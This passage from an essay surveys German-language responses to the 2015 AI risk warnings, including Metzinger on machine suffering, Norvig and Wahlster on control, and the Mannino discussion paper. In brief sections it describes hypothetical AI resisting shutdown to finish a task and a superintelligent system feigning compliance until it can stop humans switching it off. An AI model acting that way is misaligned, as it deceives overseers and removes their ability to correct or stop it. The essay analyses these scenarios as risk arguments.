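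He then explains what suffering is. A system suffers when it is in a state that feels bad and cannot help identifying with that state, so that the failed wish is its own wish. Self-awareness alone is not enough, because one can easily imagine self-aware beings that do not suffer. Nor does the system have to understand its preferences fully. It only has to want the state to end and not to come back. In the discussion paper of November 2015, of which Metzinger was a co-author, Mannino and colleagues list four conditions that a suffering machine would have to meet:

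- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can represent violations of its own preferences within that model.
- It experiences the content of the model as real and cannot distance itself from it. (Metzinger calls this "transparency".)

Metzinger ends the essay by asking whether there can be real intelligence without existential concern. He leaves the question open but clearly leans towards no, and this is the weaker part of his case. Even if pain made people clever, engineers may have other ways to make machines intelligent. And if a machine must worry about its existence to count as "really" intelligent, the answer is no by definition. A machine that resists being switched off only to finish its task, as in the research priorities document, would act as if it feared for its existence without having to meet any of the four conditions.

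### Blackmore and Norvig on control

The London psychologist Susan Blackmore comes closest to the caption's pessimists. Asked whether people will control the machines, she answers no. She argues that no designer planned the human brain, and that people are wrong to think they can now design machines that will think and want exactly what their makers intend. Digital information, she says, evolves on billions of phones, computers and servers, and programmers write programs that write other programs, which nobody fully understands any more. Blackmore compares people to the mitochondrion, once an independent cell, which became the power plant of a larger cell that absorbed it. Both cells benefited, but the mitochondrion gave up its independence.

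Blackmore's headline, "Unsere Geschöpfe beherrschen uns" ("Our creatures rule us"), suggests a conquest, but her text describes a slow merger in which people cooperate. Things that evolve can still be under human control. Dogs evolved under human breeders, and companies and customers largely decide which programs get copied. Blackmore's argument about people is stronger. She thinks they want what the machines give them too much to keep their independence, even if they see what they are giving up. If she is right, the research that the January letter calls for could succeed technically and still change little.

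Peter Norvig, research director at Google and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, had signed the letter. He begins with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. Submarines "swim" in Russian but not in English, and the choice of word doesn't change what they do. Norvig would rather find out what machines can do and whether anyone should fear it.

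The pessimists have a point, he writes, when they say that nobody knows how to build complex AI systems that are safe. But nobody knows how to build safe complex systems without AI either. He then looks for worries that are specific to AI and examines three properties:

- Adaptability: a spell checker should quickly learn a new word such as "Bitcoin", but a system that learns can also learn new mistakes.
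- Autonomy: a system that acts alone can make errors that a human would have prevented. Norvig takes this seriously, but people accept the same trade-off with other automatic technology.
- Universality: in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion and called the "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people would need to make. Norvig thinks that Good turns intelligence into a superpower.

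Norvig concludes that AI is one more tool and does not fundamentally change things. Someone who believes this could still sign the January letter, because it predicts no catastrophe and engineers also have to make sure that bridges and aircraft do what people want. Norvig advises people to design every mechanism carefully, whether or not it has a sticker reading "contains artificial intelligence". That is a good reason to support research on verification and security. He would have had more trouble endorsing Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race.

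Norvig's reply to Good is less convincing. He writes that the cleverest person he knows is not necessarily the most successful, and that the cleverest policy does not always win. But these examples stay within the human range, and the worry is about a much larger gap in intelligence. Tegmark pointed out on Edge that humans control tigers because they are smarter, although tigers are stronger. Norvig is right that some problems would need more computing power than anyone will ever have, but a machine could leave those unsolved and still outdo people at everything they care about.

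### Doubts about thinking machines

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, denies that computers can think. He says a mind consists of thinking and being, by which he means feeling. When it is most alert, it shuts out emotion to concentrate, and in sleep and dreams it mostly feels. He argues that happiness cannot be computed because it is a state of a physical object, and that computers and minds have as little in common as pumpkins and Puccini. Even if he is right, this does not settle whether computers are dangerous. Gelernter himself concedes that a computer can make attached machines act, and such a machine could injure someone without having feelings.

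The linguist Daniel Everett, of Bentley University in Massachusetts, sees thinking as the product of body, emotion, culture and the whole brain. He considers "I burn calories, therefore I am" as true as Descartes's sentence. He argues that computers cannot love or form social bonds, and that the fear that they might control people is merely the religious idea of a soul in scientific language. For him, comparing a computer's problem-solving with a human's is like comparing an Airbus's flight with an eagle's. This analogy weakens his argument, because an Airbus carries far more than an eagle and does far more damage when it crashes.

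Everett also wrote that no computer can learn a human language and that a program translating English into Mandarin speaks neither. Many people believed this in 2015. Philosophers still argue about whether such a program understands what it translates, but as a statement about what machines can do, the claim is out of date. Language models now converse in many languages. In acTVism's German-language interview *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI pointed out that they had won gold at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

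Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepts computation as the best explanation of how a brain can act intelligently, so she has no objection in principle to thinking machines. Her doubts concern learning. A computer could recognise a cat only after millions of people had photographed cats and labelled the pictures, while a baby needs a few examples. Gopnik wrote that the largest computers will not match the smallest humans as long as science knows almost nothing about children's creativity. The Süddeutsche reduced this conditional claim to "Nie so klug wie Dreijährige" ("Never as clever as three-year-olds").

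Researchers have since built machines that win mathematics competitions without first explaining how children create, so not every kind of intelligence requires the condition she set. Her point about data has held up better, because although language models learn largely from unlabelled text, they need far more words than a child ever hears.

The other three were less concerned with the dispute. The novelist Douglas Coupland thought that AI could only reflect its makers, and that people who fear an alien intelligence really fear humanity's own ugly side. The musician Brian Eno argued that people have lived happily for thousands of years with an "artificial intelligence" made up of other people's skills, and gave the example that he could not explain how the oats for his porridge had reached his cottage. Seth Lloyd, a quantum physicist at MIT, thought the "deep" in "deep learning" described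 only its many layers and found its ideas shallow, but he was glad to let it sort the post.

### Reviews of Bostrom and interviews with researchers

Searches for the period from November 2014 to spring 2015 found no essays or interviews on the warnings, and no reviews of Bostrom's *Superintelligenz*, in FAZ, Zeit, Spiegel or NZZ, though all four may have printed some. The publisher at least wanted a political debate, since the blurb of the German edition calls the book's message "eminently political".

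One philosopher in Germany, Thorn at the University of Düsseldorf, did review the original. In *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, written in English, he called the book systematic and scholarly, and said its subject is a very important field of study if its arguments are correct. That condition is sensible, given Bostrom's own doubts about the arguments. Rosengrün (2020), in *Bostrom, Nick*, reviewed a later volume of essays and introduced Bostrom as an important thinker in the AI debate. The reviewer based this partly on *Superintelligenz*, which the review dated to 2016.

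The most detailed case against the worry comes from Wahlster, who headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His interview with Computerwoche appeared in issue 23 of 2015, so probably in early June. He said that after more than 30 years in the field, his respect for human intelligence kept growing. In his view, machines were already better than people at finding regularities in very large datasets, but they had hardly any common sense and did not even reach preschool level in everyday matters. He said that no AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle, and he saw no sign of a superintelligence developing.

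This was a reasonable description of the systems of 2015, but the question was about later ones. Wahlster also had an easy opponent in Ray Kurzweil, whom the interviewer brought up and oddly called a sceptic, although he is the best-known optimist about the singularity. Wahlster replied that prominent American computer scientists had rejected Kurzweil's ideas of superintelligence and immortality, and complained that people without scientific standing in the field were raising exaggerated expectations. That does not answer Russell, who has such standing and whose argument about control does not depend on Kurzweil's forecasts.

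Wahlster still wanted to take the public's fears seriously, and much of what he proposed is also in the research priorities document. He called for work on reliability and on protection against cyberattacks, which are especially dangerous because abnormal behaviour in such complex software may go unnoticed at first. He recommended proving mathematically that small, safety-critical modules contain no programming errors. Above all, he wanted learning systems to explain their suggestions. If software in a nuclear power plant recommends an emergency shutdown, the operator must be able to ask why, and should not shut the plant down if the explanation makes no sense.

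The problem in this example is hard because doing nothing in a real emergency may be the more dangerous choice, and an operator who fails to understand a correct explanation could cause the accident. Wahlster also asked only for explanations that make a decision plausible, and such explanations can be false.

No interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2014 or 2015 turned up. Deutsche Telekom published *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* in April 2017. Schmidhuber, co-director of IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory that had received an FLI grant, was very optimistic in it. He said that anyone who can build an AI worthy of the name has solved all other problems, because the AI can be put to work on them. He assumes that the AI will do the work people give it, which is what the January letter wanted researchers to ensure.

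Raúl Rojas, a computer scientist who worked for many years at the Free University of Berlin, also appears only later. APuZ (2018), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, summarised his view of robots with feelings as "unvorstellbar" (unimaginable). Metzinger had considered such robots conceivable and worried about them. In Porsche's company magazine, Rojas later distinguished weak AI, which has a single ability such as playing chess or driving, from strong AI, which would creatively solve problems nobody had programmed it for. Hawking's December warning was about strong AI, not weak AI such as the simple speech system he found useful.

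The strongest case for the worry is in a later Süddeutsche interview with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had supported the Puerto Rico conference. Worldcrunch published it in English without a date, but it must be from 2016 because a 2015 film is described in it as "from last year". This time the newspaper began with Hawking and Musk. Like Bostrom, Tallinn compared people's position with that of gorillas. He feared hostile machines less than very capable ones that do not care about people.

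The interviewer asked whether an AI wouldn't need robots to act. Tallinn replied that a person locked in a basement with a billion dollars and an internet connection could do a lot of harm. His reply answers Gelernter's point about attached machines better than anything on the January 2015 page. But the introduction wrongly places FLI at Oxford, and the only open letter mentioned in the interview is the July one.

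### The discussion paper of November 2015

*Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks"), by Mannino and colleagues, gives the most complete German argument for concern from that year. When a great deal is at stake, they write, expensive precautions are worthwhile even if the probability of harm is low. A precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp pays for itself if Δp × L is greater than c. With invented figures, a precaution costing 1 billion euros would be worth buying if it lowered the probability of a 1,000 billion euro loss by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

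Nobody knows Δp for superintelligence, however. If L is human extinction, almost any guess above zero justifies enormous spending, and the same reasoning applies to every other imaginable catastrophe. Mannino and his colleagues require only that the probability be more than "infinitesimal", which excludes very little. They add that where experts disagree, nobody should put too much trust in their own opinion. This counts against confident alarm as well as confident dismissals.

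The case made by Mannino and his colleagues does not depend on tiny probabilities. They cite a survey, reported by Bostrom, of the hundred most cited AI experts, most of whom thought that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century. Tegmark reported from Puerto Rico that most of the AI researchers there put the chance of this happening within their lifetimes above 50%. These estimates are only opinions, and they varied widely, but Mannino and his colleagues could fairly write that it was completely wrong to dismiss superintelligence as "science fiction", the term Wahlster had used a few months earlier.

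They also address the objection that people could simply switch the system off. They argue that a superintelligent system would foresee this and behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to stop them. Their definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is conscious, so Gelernter's and Everett's doubts do not affect the argument.

For the AI of the near future they adopt four principles from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Experts should be able to understand how a system works and predict what it will do, early enough to intervene. Outsiders should not be able to manipulate it easily, and if something goes wrong, it should be clear who is responsible. The other proposals are aimed at governments and funders:

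- Applicants for AI research money should have to describe the safety aspects of their projects and the precautions they have taken.
- Countries should cooperate on AI research as they do on particle physics at CERN, to avoid an arms race in which speed matters more than safety.
- Ethics committees, like those for animal experiments, should supervise research on brain-like computers that might be able to suffer.

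The third proposal comes from Metzinger's concern that a small moral error could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale if people wrongly classify a type of computer as unconscious and then make very many copies of it. The foundation had an interest in the paper's recommendations, since it listed itself among the organisations that deserved support.

Eight professors from Germany and Switzerland, four of whom held chairs in AI or machine learning, backed the paper's main points. One was Franz Josef Radermacher of Ulm, who had published his own long report on machine intelligence that July (FAW/n 2015). Schmidhuber had advised on the chapters about superintelligence and consciousness. Their involvement made it hard to argue that only outsiders took the subject seriously, as Wahlster's complaint about popular writers might suggest.

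Mannino and his colleagues cite the BBC for Hawking's warning and, for Musk, the Guardian's report on his donation. They misdate both, giving 2015 for the BBC report of December 2014 and 2014 for the Guardian report of January 2015. The BBC was the obvious source because Hawking had given it the interview, but they could just as well have cited a German report on the donation. They cite Brockman's book of answers to the Edge question to show that prominent people had stressed the urgency of the subject that year. They do not mention the January letter in the text.

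They do cite a 2015 Spiegel article headlined "Denkende Waffen: Künstliche-Intelligenz-Forscher warnen vor Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("Thinking weapons: AI researchers warn of AI"), which is known only from the citation. Its web address mentions autonomous weapons, Musk and Hawking, so the article is about the July letter, though without its first two words the headline could easily belong to a report on the January one.
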